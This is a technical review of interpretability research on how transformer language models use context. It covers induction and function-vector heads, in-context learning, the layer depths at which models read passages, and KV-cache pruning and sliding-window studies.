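$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, h := \bar{a}_h) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

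Induction heads were mostly in early and middle layers, and function-vector heads were in slightly later ones. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both induction score and function-vector score. The two scores were still related, since heads in the top 2% on one typically ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

Some induction heads are also function-vector heads, which can make induction heads look more important than they are. Yin and Steinhardt found that replacing the outputs of the top induction heads with averages reduced few-shot accuracy more than doing the same to random heads. But when they left intact any induction head that was also a top function-vector head, the damage in models above a billion parameters was no greater than with random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still did serious damage, and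 the gap between the two effects grew with model size.

The comparison slightly favors function-vector heads. They are chosen because they improve answers to few-shot prompts, while induction heads are chosen only for their attention pattern on random tokens, so function-vector heads are likely to matter more in a few-shot test. However, Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks to select heads and to measure the effect of ablating them, so the selected heads are at least useful beyond the tasks used to select them.

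They attribute the disagreement with earlier work mainly to how in-context learning was measured. The earlier work compared the model's loss at the 500th token of an ordinary text with its loss at the 50th, which shows how much the model benefits from having read more. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but no function-vector heads became induction heads.

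The behavior of function-vector heads is consistent with information passing through the label words. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that these heads attend most strongly to the output of each example. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, Bakalova and colleagues found that the examples first exchange information with one another in the lower half of the layers, and that function-vector heads in the middle and upper layers then mostly carry information from the example outputs to the final position.

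This exchange matters most when single examples are misleading. Bakalova and colleagues asked the model to put verbs into the past tense, but seven of the ten examples used verbs like "put", whose past tense looks the same. On their own, those seven look like a copying task. The full model still scored 95%. When no example could receive information from another, it scored 56% on these prompts and 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. Further transplants indicated that information about the ambiguous examples has to reach the three clear ones, perhaps so that the clear ones can override them.

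The heads in Gemma did not favor examples that resembled the new case. Accuracy hardly changed when Bakalova and colleagues replaced the queries or keys with those from other prompts for the same task. But the heads in Qwen3-4B selected the labels whose class matched the new sentence. The tasks probably explain the difference. Every country-capital pair demonstrates the same rule, but only half of the examples labeled "foo" or "bar" carry the label that is correct for the new sentence.

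### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) distinguishes recognizing a task the model already knows from learning a new mapping between inputs and labels. Its test of recognition assigns the usual labels to the examples at random, and its test of learning replaces the labels with abstract symbols. Recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples, but learning did.

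Sia and colleagues state that they study task recognition. Five sentence pairs cannot teach a model French, so the layer at which their curves level off shows when the model has identified the task. This fits their finding that the number of examples hardly affected that layer in GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The result should not be extended to tasks in which the examples supply the mapping. In Qwen3-4B, the final position picks up which invented label belongs to which class at a depth where Llama 3.1 8B no longer needs example translations. The number of examples also matters much more here. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B chose the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six.

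Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads for the two abilities, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 3 8B. They counted a head as a recognition head if its output pointed strongly toward the prompt's label words in general, and as a learning head if it favored the correct label over the others. They removed the top 3% of each kind and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. When the learning heads were removed, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels.

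The recognition heads were significantly deeper than the learning heads, whereas recognition happened early in the translation experiments. These results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues scored heads by how directly their output promotes the label words. This favors heads that help produce the answer, so a lower layer could identify the task without scoring highly. Classification also requires the model to produce particular words from the examples. Translation does not, so the model can stop attending to the examples once it has identified the target language.

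In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) similarly distinguish working out an answer from expressing it in the prompt's labels. They located the two functions in specific layers of four models, including Llama 3.1 70B.

### Hundreds of examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, note that most studies of how in-context learning works used fewer than ten examples, and they gave models up to about 2,000. In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to handle 80,000 tokens of context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets, most of which had 50 or more labels.

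To find out why extra examples help, Bertsch and colleagues divided the examples into blocks and restricted which blocks could attend to each other. Each example could attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block, which served as an attention sink. The new case could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, a set of bank customers' requests with 77 labels, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the accuracy of full attention. They conclude that extra examples help mainly because the model can retrieve relevant ones when it answers, and less because the examples attend to one another.

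Some exchange between examples is still necessary, since accuracy was close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten. With blocks of 50, an example could attend to as many as 199 others, because it also had access to the neighboring blocks and the first block. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted 1,169 examples by label, so that each was surrounded by others with the same label, accuracy on a dataset with 151 labels fell by 25.7 points. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on having examples with different labels near each other, which is consistent with the exchange that Bakalova and colleagues found in short prompts. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) builds on the same pattern with a method that processes the examples in blocks once, then selects part of the stored cache for each new case.

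If a model searches its own prompt for relevant examples, selecting them in advance should matter less as the prompt grows. One study found that on Banking-77, selecting examples by shared keywords improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) argues that the study still overstates the benefit of selection, because its models had context windows of fewer than 100,000 tokens.

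Some tasks with many examples require more than retrieval. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks that a model can solve by finding the most similar examples from tasks that require it to understand all of them. Of the 12 long-context models tested, the best performed well on the first kind up to 64,000 tokens, but many got significantly worse on the second kind at only 16,000 tokens.

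None of these studies blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer upward, so they do not show at what depth a model can stop attending to hundreds of examples. If the final position has to find relevant examples among many, it probably does so at the same depth as other lookups, which is above the middle layer in most models. The translation results would then underestimate this depth for long prompts.

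Modest increases in prompt length can change how heads attend to the examples. Gao and Gao used prompts with 12 examples to fit a formula for how much attention each head gives to matching labels. The formula worked for prompts with fewer examples per class, but with 18 examples it overestimated this attention for more than 90% of heads. One head in layer 29 of Qwen3-4B gave a total of 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so each label received less.

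## Until what depth does a model need to read the passage it is asked about?

The depth varies a lot between models. Llama 2 7B could still answer questions about a paragraph after experimenters destroyed the paragraph's content at about layer 26 of 32. Mistral 7B, which also has 32 layers, did worse whichever layer they chose. Experiments that block particular links find that most of the reading happens between the middle of the stack and about three quarters of the way up, close to where models look up a single stated fact.

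### Scrambling or freezing the earlier tokens

The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who in 2024 tested four models that are small and dated by current standards. They gave three of them (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B) 194 questions about capital cities, 1,000 SQuAD questions, and 100 news articles to summarize from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. These three were poor at arithmetic, so they used the fourth, Llemma 7B, which was trained for mathematics, for sums with two or three single-digit numbers.

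At each layer in turn, the researchers froze the vectors of all earlier tokens, replaced them with noise, or skipped every attention block from that layer up. The table gives the lowest layer at which performance matched the intact model's.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | about 15 | 20–25 | 20–25 |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
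| SQuAD | Yi 6B | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral 7B | 30 | never | never |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 2 7B | 20 | never | never |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Yi 6B | near the top | near the top | near the top |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Mistral 7B | close, but never | never | never |
| Sums | Llemma 7B | 16 | about 29 | never |

Freezing becomes harmless once the passage needs no further processing, but noise becomes harmless only once the current token has finished drawing information from the passage. For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the paragraph is fully processed by layers 18–20, but the model continues to read it until layers 25–27. The gap is widest for sums, where the numbers are fully processed by layer 16 and Llemma reads them until about three layers from the top. The curves for sums of two and three numbers were similar, although Llemma got about 80% of the two-number sums right and only about 50%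 of the three-number sums.

The capitals task gives the cleanest results, but its prompt contains only a worked example and the question, so the model recalls the answer from training instead of reading it in a passage. The models disagree most on the two tasks that do require reading a text. Mistral's match at layer 30 is weak evidence because only two layers are left to freeze, and Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the model as not robust to any manipulation on SQuAD.

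Even so, the scores of Mistral and Yi changed abruptly with the layer at which the noise was added. They were at chance up to a layer somewhere between 15 and 23, and much better above it. By that layer, the models seem to have taken most of what they needed from the paragraph. The rest of the loss may have to do with the form of the answer. A SQuAD answer often has several tokens and must match the reference exactly, and the noise also covers the answer tokens that the model has already written. For each new token, the model then has to find its place in the paragraph again using only the layers below the noise.

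Skipping attention did about as much harm as noise on capitals, SQuAD and the news summaries, but it reduced Llemma's accuracy on sums to chance in all cases. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token in a sum matters, so the model needs attention all the way to the top layer. Their noise results don't fit this explanation, because Llemma tolerated noise in the top 10% of layers and so no longer needed the content of the numbers there. Even when the other tokens are useless, an attention block contributes something, because the current token also attends to itself. The MLP blocks learned to work with that contribution in their input, and losing it may have ruined the sums.

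The noise also replaces the first token's vector, which destroys the attention sink. This is probably not the main cause of the damage on SQuAD, because skipping attention in the upper layers did similar harm, and a sink has no function in layers without attention blocks.

### Gathering first and processing later

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz inferred from these results that a model works in two phases. It gathers information from earlier tokens in the lower layers, then processes that information at the current position in the upper layers.

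Later measurements on larger models partly support them. Csordás and colleagues ran ten GSM8K problems through the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured the ratio of each block's output size to that of the residual stream. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the stack, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The predictions they decoded from intermediate vectors began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth. However, skipping an upper layer changed the model's output about as much as skipping a lower one, so a small contribution can still matter.

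Csordás and colleagues also erased single tokens in a simple arithmetic problem given to the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. Each token mattered until about the middle of the stack and hardly at all above it, whereas Llemma needed its numbers until almost the top. The methods probably account for much of the difference. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token at a time with an average vector, so the model could still get that token's content from other tokens that had already picked it up. The Llemma experiment replaced all earlier tokens at once with random vectors.

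The retrieval experiments on Qwen3-8B contradict a strict division into phases, since the final position reads a name only in the second half of the 36 layers, partly near the top. He and colleagues found that the lower layers contribute indirectly. They repeated the genie-in-a-bottle experiment, but let the layers outside the window attend to the name's position, which held an unrelated word in those layers. Success generally rose, especially for windows in the high layers, even though the unrelated word should have competed with the name. Lower layers may therefore help determine which position to attend to, while later layers read the name itself.

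*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) appears to reverse the order, describing models as early guessers and "late contextual integrators". In the lower layers, the top-ranked prediction tends to be a common word, and later layers replace it with one that fits the context. But this account is based on the predictions at each layer, and information can reach the final position well before it changes the top-ranked word. If that happens here, the two accounts are compatible. The study also finds that models settle on function words early and need more layers for content words and recalled facts, which suggests that the boundary between the phases moves with the task.

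### Blocking links to a text

Attention knockout can separate the passage from the question, which noise and freezing cannot do because they act on all earlier tokens together. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) applied it to Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses among options for a given text. Laya is an encoder, so it has no causal mask and every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its input contains the text, a question and the options. Each option has a marker token followed by a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model scores each option at its marker.

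To find out what the markers read, Khan and colleagues moved each name onto another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya then followed the name in 66.9% of 320 questions. They blocked one kind of link at a time in windows of four layers:

- When the markers could not attend to their own names in layers 14–17, the model followed the name in only 16.2% of questions. Its accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%.
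- Blocking the descriptions in the same layers had the opposite effect. On two sets of options kept aside for testing, the share of answers that followed the name rose from 75.0% to 90.6%.
- Blocking the markers' links to the question, the text or the other options changed the overall rate by at most 5.9 points in any window.

Windows that ended below layer 14 or started above layer 19 had much less effect on the names. Transplants gave similar results. Copying the markers' vectors from the unaltered input did almost nothing below layer 13 but largely repaired the answer from layer 16 onward. Copying the name tokens' vectors worked up to layer 15 and then quickly lost its effect. Layers 14–19 lie at 0.50–0.68 of the depth, whereas Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers.

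Many heads contributed. Ablating any single head lowered the rate by at most 8.8 points, and the amount of attention that a head gave to the names did not predict its effect. Training with randomized names did not stop the model from using them. A version of Laya trained this way mostly followed the descriptions, but when Khan and colleagues blocked its attention to the descriptions, it followed the names in more than half of the questions. This version was still reading both, but the descriptions normally determined its answer.

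*Deneb-Vritra* provides less evidence about the text itself. Accuracy on unaltered questions was still 90.3% when the markers could not attend to the text in any of the 28 encoder layers. But the markers could still have read the text in two further attention layers on top of the encoder, which mix all the tokens before the model scores the options and which the knockouts left intact. The result therefore does not establish that the text reaches the markers through other tokens.

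More direct evidence comes from a text-generating model. Llama 3 8B completes "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but if a sentence about the Honda Civic comes first, it answers "Japanese". In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced this effect by adding noise to the irrelevant sentence's embeddings and then restoring the original vectors, one position and one layer at a time. The irrelevant sentence's content reached the final position from layer 17 of 32 onward, while the question's content reached it from layer 8 onward.

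They then stopped the final position from attending to the sentence in only two layers, where the transfer begins and where it is largest. These were layers 17 and 24 in Llama 3 8B, 18 and 24 in Mistral 7B, and 19 and 24 in Pythia 6.9B, all of which have 32 layers. Out of 1,000 prompts per model in which the sentence had determined the answer, the answer switched to one based on the question in 465 for Llama, 437 for Mistral and 470 for Pythia.

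| Llama 3 8B: final position cannot attend to | Answer affected | No block | Layers 17 and 24 | Two random lower layers | Two random higher layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the irrelevant sentence | based on the sentence | 25.5% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| the question | based on the question | 35.2% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 33.4% |

The probabilities in the first row show that layers 17 and 24 matter more than others for reading the sentence. In the second row, ablating two random lower layers did as much damage as ablating the chosen pair, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Therefore, no pair of layers is as critical for reading the question, and the models read much of it in lower layers.

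Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about comprehension. First, the block seems to have covered the first token too, so the attention weight that normally goes to this sink went to the question's tokens instead. The random layers share this problem, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Second, the sentence was irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues measured the depth at which a model takes in unwanted content, and it may handle a necessary passage differently.

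Vision-language models read images at a similar depth. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 of them on questions they answered better when other questions about the same image came first. It blocked attention from the questions to the image in one window of layers at a time, each covering about a sixth of the model. In 12 of the models, blocking did the most damage when the window was centered at 30–64% of the depth, and blocking deep layers lowered performance by at most 5%.

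### When the words do not match

A model can sometimes find the right sentence in a long document just by matching words with the question, and *S3-Attention* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this works fairly well on common benchmarks. The system converts the question's queries and the document's keys at chosen layers into sparse sets of features, then compares them to select evidence. It passes only the best-matching stretches of text to the model, which answers with all its layers intact. The experiment therefore compares how well different layers locate the evidence, but does not ablate the model's own reading.

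| Model | Questions about | Layer 0 only (F1) | Layer 0 plus three deeper layers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | research papers (Qasper) | 21.41 | 22.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | stories (NarrativeQA) | 15.56 | 16.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | linked facts (HotpotQA) | 27.84 | 26.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | research papers (Qasper) | 20.35 | 20.21 |

F1 measures the overlap between an answer and the reference, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The gains from adding deeper layers are too small and irregular to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that shallow layers are insufficient for complex reading. On NarrativeQA, adding only one or two deeper layers produced lower scores than layer 0 alone. It is more informative that layer 0 performed well. No attention has taken place before layer 0, so a key there depends only on the token itself and its position, and a match is close to a match between words.

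NoLiMa, a variant of the needle test, makes word matching much less useful. Its questions refer to the needle indirectly, so the model has to understand what the needle implies. For example, a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and contribute the name "Yuki". Because copying scores miss such heads, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* introduced LOCOS, a method that measures what a head writes. For a head at position $i$, the contribution of token $j$ to the answer $y$ is

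$$\phi_j = u_y^{\top}\,(a_{ij}\,W_O\,v_j)$$

where $W_O$ is the head's output matrix and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $y$. A head's score is the sum of $\phi_j$ over the needle, minus the average sum for an equally long stretch of the other text.

The researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with an average query, which makes their attention independent of the text's content. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 of the 1,152 heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' copying score reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference. The scores of four of the other five models also fell to nearly zero, and Qwen3-32B's fell to 0.077.

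LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so ablating them might do some damage whether or not they read the needle. To test this, the researchers ablated other heads that raised the answer's logit mainly by using text outside the needle, and scores stayed near normal. Without the 50 selected heads, the models could still name the country a city is in, answer questions about well-known facts, and add or subtract two numbers. The arithmetic questions included the numbers, so the models could evidently still take information from a short prompt that required no search.

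Two further tests, MuSiQue and BABILong, used longer texts. MuSiQue consists of multi-hop questions, and BABILong requires following an object through a story in which several people move around and pick things up. Ablating the 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Across six models and both tests, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 in eight of the twelve cases. On MuSiQue, however, ablating the copying heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 3.1 32B. Multi-hop questions thus seem to require both kinds of head.

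The ten highest-scoring groups of heads (those that share keys and values) lie at very different depths:

| Model | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29–34 of 36 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30–38 of 40 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54–62 of 64 | 0.84–0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–53 of 62 | 0.66–0.85 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 27–57 of 64 | 0.42–0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0–47 of 48 | 0.00–0.98 |

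*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* cautions against taking the Qwen3 rows as evidence that comprehension happens near the top, because its score, LOCOS, counts only what a head contributes directly to the answer's logit. This favors heads with few layers above them, while lower heads may supply information that later layers still have to convert. As a check, the researchers transplanted the output of one head at a time in Qwen3-8B. The ten most influential heads were again high in the stack, in layers 22–35, but only two of them were among the top ten by LOCOS. In the same model, He and colleagues found a second group of layers near the top that delivers names, so the evidence for late reading in Qwen3-8B does not depend on LOCOS alone.

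### Retrieval with more processing

None of these studies tested whether a model must read a passage up to a higher layer to understand it than to copy from it. One could test this by asking a literal and an indirect question about the same passage, hiding the passage from layer $l$ upward in both cases, and checking whether the model needs the passage up to a higher layer for the indirect question.

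The indirect evidence suggests that comprehension is retrieval with additional processing. Ablating the LOCOS heads also lowered scores on the ordinary needle test in five of six models, though by less than on NoLiMa, so the heads that copy overlap with the heads that convert meaning. Wu and colleagues had already lowered scores on questions about news articles by masking copying heads. The depths overlap too, since Laya reads its options and Llama 3 8B takes in the irrelevant sentence at roughly the same depth as the lookups in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

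Some of the extra processing happens at the passage's tokens before the final position reads them. Llama 2 7B tolerated freezing from about layer 15 on capitals but only from layers 18–20 on SQuAD. For Yi 6B, the starting layer rose from about 15 on capitals to 25 on SQuAD. A paragraph's tokens apparently need more layers than a short question's before the model can use them, although the longer text and stricter answer format could also contribute to the difference. More processing happens during the reading itself, when an attention head's output matrix turns the token the head attends to into a different word.

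A model may not need to read a passage through as many layers as it normally does. After retraining, Llama 3.1 8B could do without nearly all of its prompt in the top eight layers, with almost no loss on benchmarks.

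## Can upper layers do without a long prompt?

The retrained Llama 3.1 8B still works when its top layers have no access to the prompt, even if the prompt is about 130,000 tokens long. Without the retraining, the model still answers questions normally when the top four of its 32 layers have no access to the prompt, but it does much worse when the top eight have none.

The results in this section come from engineers trying to shrink the KV cache by finding layers that can drop some or all of the prompt's tokens. Each method is also an ablation, often with longer prompts than most of the experiments described so far used.

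### Training a model to read its prompt in the lower layers

Oh and colleagues call their method SPEED. Prompt tokens pass through only the first $K$ layers, while generated tokens pass through all of them. If $s$ is the first token, $X$ the rest of the prompt and $D$ the tokens generated so far, a generated token in layer $l$ can attend to

$$V_l = \begin{cases} \{s\} \cup X \cup D & \text{if } l < K \\ \{s\} \cup D & \text{if } l \ge K \end{cases}$$

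The first token stays visible because it serves as an attention sink, but another version hides it too. Oh and colleagues trained the base model on about 178,500 instruction examples, once with full attention and once for each cutoff, with otherwise identical settings. The restriction applied during training, so the upper layers could adjust to it.

| $K$ | Average without first token | Average with first token | Knowledge | Reasoning | Code | Math | Following instructions |
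|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (full model) | – | 51.4 | 44.9 | 57.8 | 74.6 | 46.6 | 36.1 |
| 28 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 45.7 | 57.0 | 75.2 | 46.6 | 34.9 |
| 24 | 49.1 | 51.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 49.9 | 45.1 | 56.1 | 75.5 | 42.9 | 32.3 |
| 16 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 71.0 | 40.6 | 29.9 |

The category scores are for the version that keeps the first token. At $K = 24$, keeping it raised the average score from 49.1 to 51.2. About two fifths of that gain came from PopQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers from memory. The model got stuck repeating itself in 10.3% of its PopQA answers without the first token and in none with it. The first token therefore seems to help mainly by keeping generation stable, which fits its role as an attention sink.

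Oh and colleagues point to a sharp drop in the mathematics score at $K = 16$, from 46.6 to 40.6 with the first token and to about 36 without it. The reasoning score fell further, by 13.8 points. Among the 11 tests, the largest loss was on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a paragraph. The score on GSM8K fell by only 4.8 points.

Performance on code hardly dropped at any cutoff. In the full model, generated tokens attended to the prompt most selectively in layer 2 for code and in layers 12–14 for the other four categories. This matches the cutoff results, although selective attention alone does not show that the model uses the tokens it attends to.

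The upper layers still need some attention between tokens. Oh and colleagues also tested a version in which each generated token could attend only to itself and the first token in layers above the cutoff. The average fell from 51.2 to 47.2 at $K = 24$, and from 51.3 to 50.0 at $K = 28$. Generated tokens carry information that they took from the prompt in lower layers, and attention in the upper layers may normally move some of it between them. The model may also just need access to the text it has already generated.

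### Dispensable or unused?

If a retrained model works without the prompt in its top eight layers, access to the prompt there is dispensable. It does not follow that the original model left this access unused, because training may have changed where the model reads. Oh and colleagues also imposed the cutoff on the full model without retraining it, which allows a direct comparison:

| Model | Layers that see the prompt | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Needle test | News summaries |
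|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0–31 | 55.4 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 93.3 | 24.7 |
| Not retrained | 0–27 | 55.3 | 77.5 | 48.1 | 93.2 | 20.8 |
| Not retrained | 0–23 | 37.5 | 66.9 | 35.3 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| Retrained | 0–27 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 47.3 | 89.3 | 25.8 |
| Retrained | 0–23 | 55.4 | 78.9 | 46.3 | 94.7 | 24.6 |
| Retrained | 0–19 | 51.0 | 71.9 | 42.9 | 96.8 | 23.1 |
| Retrained | 0–15 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 22.1 | 44.2 | 22.4 |

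In the first three tests, the model answers questions about supplied documents, and the needle test uses texts of up to about 130,000 tokens. The columns for these four tests show the percentage of exactly correct answers, and the last column shows the similarity to a reference summary.

Hiding the prompt from layers 24–31 lowered HotpotQA accuracy by 17.9 points, but retraining eliminated the loss. The original model therefore depended on attention in those layers but could learn to do without it. Hiding the prompt from just the top four layers left question answering intact but made summaries worse. The test without retraining seems to have also hidden the first token from the affected layers, so losing the attention sink may explain part of the drop in performance.

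On the needle test, the retrained model's accuracy was 96.8% at $K = 20$ and 44.2% at $K = 16$. This drop fits Bick and colleagues' finding that the gather and aggregate heads in Llama 3.1 8B are in layers 16 and 17, because $K = 16$ hides the prompt from both layers, while $K = 20$ leaves them with full access.

Yet a model with this architecture can retrieve without reading the prompt in those two layers. In another experiment, Oh and colleagues started from Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a small set of added weights on HotpotQA questions. At $K = 16$, this model scored 88.8% on the needle test and 55.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 97.7% and 60.8% for a full-depth model with the same extra training. The two $K = 16$ models differ in both starting point and training, so comparing them does not isolate the cause. The comparison does show that the lowest workable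 cutoff depends on how the model was trained, so the cutoff can't be used to identify the layers where the original model reads the prompt.

Experiments without retraining are better evidence on that question. In Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's noise experiments, an unmodified Llama 2 7B needed a paragraph up to layers 25–27 of 32. The retrained Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the full model with an earlier cutoff, at layer 24.

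### Removing context from the lower layers

A model can also lose context in its lower layers. *CoMem* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) split documents into 512-token chunks, ran each chunk separately through layers 0–11 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, and stored the resulting vectors. For each question, a keyword search picked up to 12 chunks, and layers 12–35 processed them together with the question. So in the first 12 layers, chunks could not attend to each other and the question could not attend to the document.

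Without retraining, this nearly destroyed retrieval. On a needle test with several keys, the model scored 8% with 8K tokens and 3% with 16K. Liu and colleagues then added weights to layers 12–35 and trained them to imitate the intact model, which raised the scores to 91% and 95%.

To explain the remaining errors, the researchers changed one thing at a time on the same kind of test, starting from the retrained model's accuracy of 92.5%. Letting the lower layers see the preceding document while processing each chunk raised accuracy to 100%. When each chunk got its original position numbers without that context, accuracy fell to 88%. The errors therefore came from missing context. Giving each chunk just the 32 tokens before it was enough to raise accuracy to 98.5%.

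Some of those 32-token gains may come from needles that a chunk boundary had cut in two. But training newly added weights in layers 0–11 also produced 98.5%, with no extra context. The isolated chunks must already have contained most of the necessary information, in a form that the upper layers could not use. The lower layers' access to the rest of the document was therefore also largely unnecessary on this test, although the original model relied on it. Results were worse on other tests. On LongEval, a synthetic retrieval test, the retrained model scored 69.0%, compared with 97.2% when all layers processed the same chunks together.

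Even after retraining, the model retrieved poorly when the chunks were kept separate until layer 18. On a broader set of retrieval tests, it scored 98.3 when the chunks were joined at layer 6, 96.1 at layer 12 and 55.4 at layer 18. The sharp drop comes between 0.33 and 0.50 of the model's depth. In Gemma 2 2B, the word in a question picks up its pointer to the answer at about the same depth (0.31–0.46). Layer 18 may therefore be too late for the question to first get access to the document. Joining the chunks later also left fewer layers to retrain, which could have contributed to the drop.

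### Choosing which layers see the whole prompt

A sliding window is a milder restriction, because each token can still attend to the text just before it. Several studies from 2026 use ablations to decide which layers keep full attention and which get a window.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, did this for a version of Qwen3-4B with 36 layers, without retraining it. They first restricted every layer to a window of 2,048 tokens plus the first ten tokens of the prompt. They then restored full attention in one layer at a time and measured the improvement:

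$$\Delta_l = \mathcal{L}(\text{window in layer } l) - \mathcal{L}(\text{full attention in layer } l)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, so a large $\Delta_l$ means that layer $l$ benefits from seeing distant tokens. The nine layers with the largest $\Delta_l$ kept full attention. The final test had 500 questions about chat histories averaging about 24,000 tokens.

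| Layers with full attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| Every second layer | 65.0% |
| 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21, 34 (largest $\Delta_l$) | 64.6% |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32 | 54.2% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 26, 29, 31, 33 (chosen by their attention patterns) | 38.2% |

The window applied only while the model processed the prompt, and generated tokens could attend to everything in every layer. The experiment therefore shows which layers need to pass information between distant prompt tokens, but not which layers read the prompt during generation. Five of the nine selected layers lie at 0.25–0.42 of the depth, below the usual depth of the final lookup and close to the layers that prepare the question words for it in other models. The worst selection had no layers between 7 and 25.

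An automated research system designed and ran this study, and human researchers reviewed it. To show that $\Delta_l$ reflects a need for distant tokens and not general sensitivity, the study compared its ranking of layers with one from 1,500-token prompts and found little agreement. This control is weaker than it seems because those prompts fit inside the window. Full attention makes no real difference there, so the second ranking is probably numerical noise. The method also restores one layer at a time, so it can miss layers that help only in combination, such as a pair that relays information.

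*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite approach and disables one layer at a time in an otherwise intact model. It sets the layer's query and key matrices to zero, which makes all attention scores equal, so the layer averages over every token it can attend to instead of selecting among them. The paper defines the retrieval layers as the quarter that hurt retrieval most when disabled. Like other single-layer ablations, this can miss a layer if other layers can do its job.

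The choice of score also affects which layers appear to need the whole prompt. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) modified OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which alternates between layers with a 128-token window and layers with full attention. Their usual score measures how much a change to one layer alters the model's last vectors before it predicts the next token. Most next tokens depend on nearby text, so this score can miss a layer that matters only for distant information. They therefore tested each full-attention layer on a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, and gave eight of the 18 a window of 8,192 tokens. After they had also removed a quarter of the model's expert blocks and retrained it, its average accuracy at least matched the original's. Like the results of SPEED, this shows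 that those eight layers did not need full attention.

Training can influence which layers retrieve. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trained models from scratch with a mix of windowed and full-attention layers. Retrieval heads in the full-attention layers began to learn much earlier with small windows than with large ones, and noticeably fewer strong retrieval heads formed in those layers with a 2,048-token window. The paper suggests that a large window already handles most of the connections the training text requires, so the full-attention layers are under less pressure to learn retrieval.

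### Dropping only some of the tokens

Cache pruning keeps the tokens that seem most important and discards the rest. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, rated each token $j$ by the total attention it received from later tokens:

$$s_j^{\,l} = \sum_{i > j} a_{ij}^{\,l}$$

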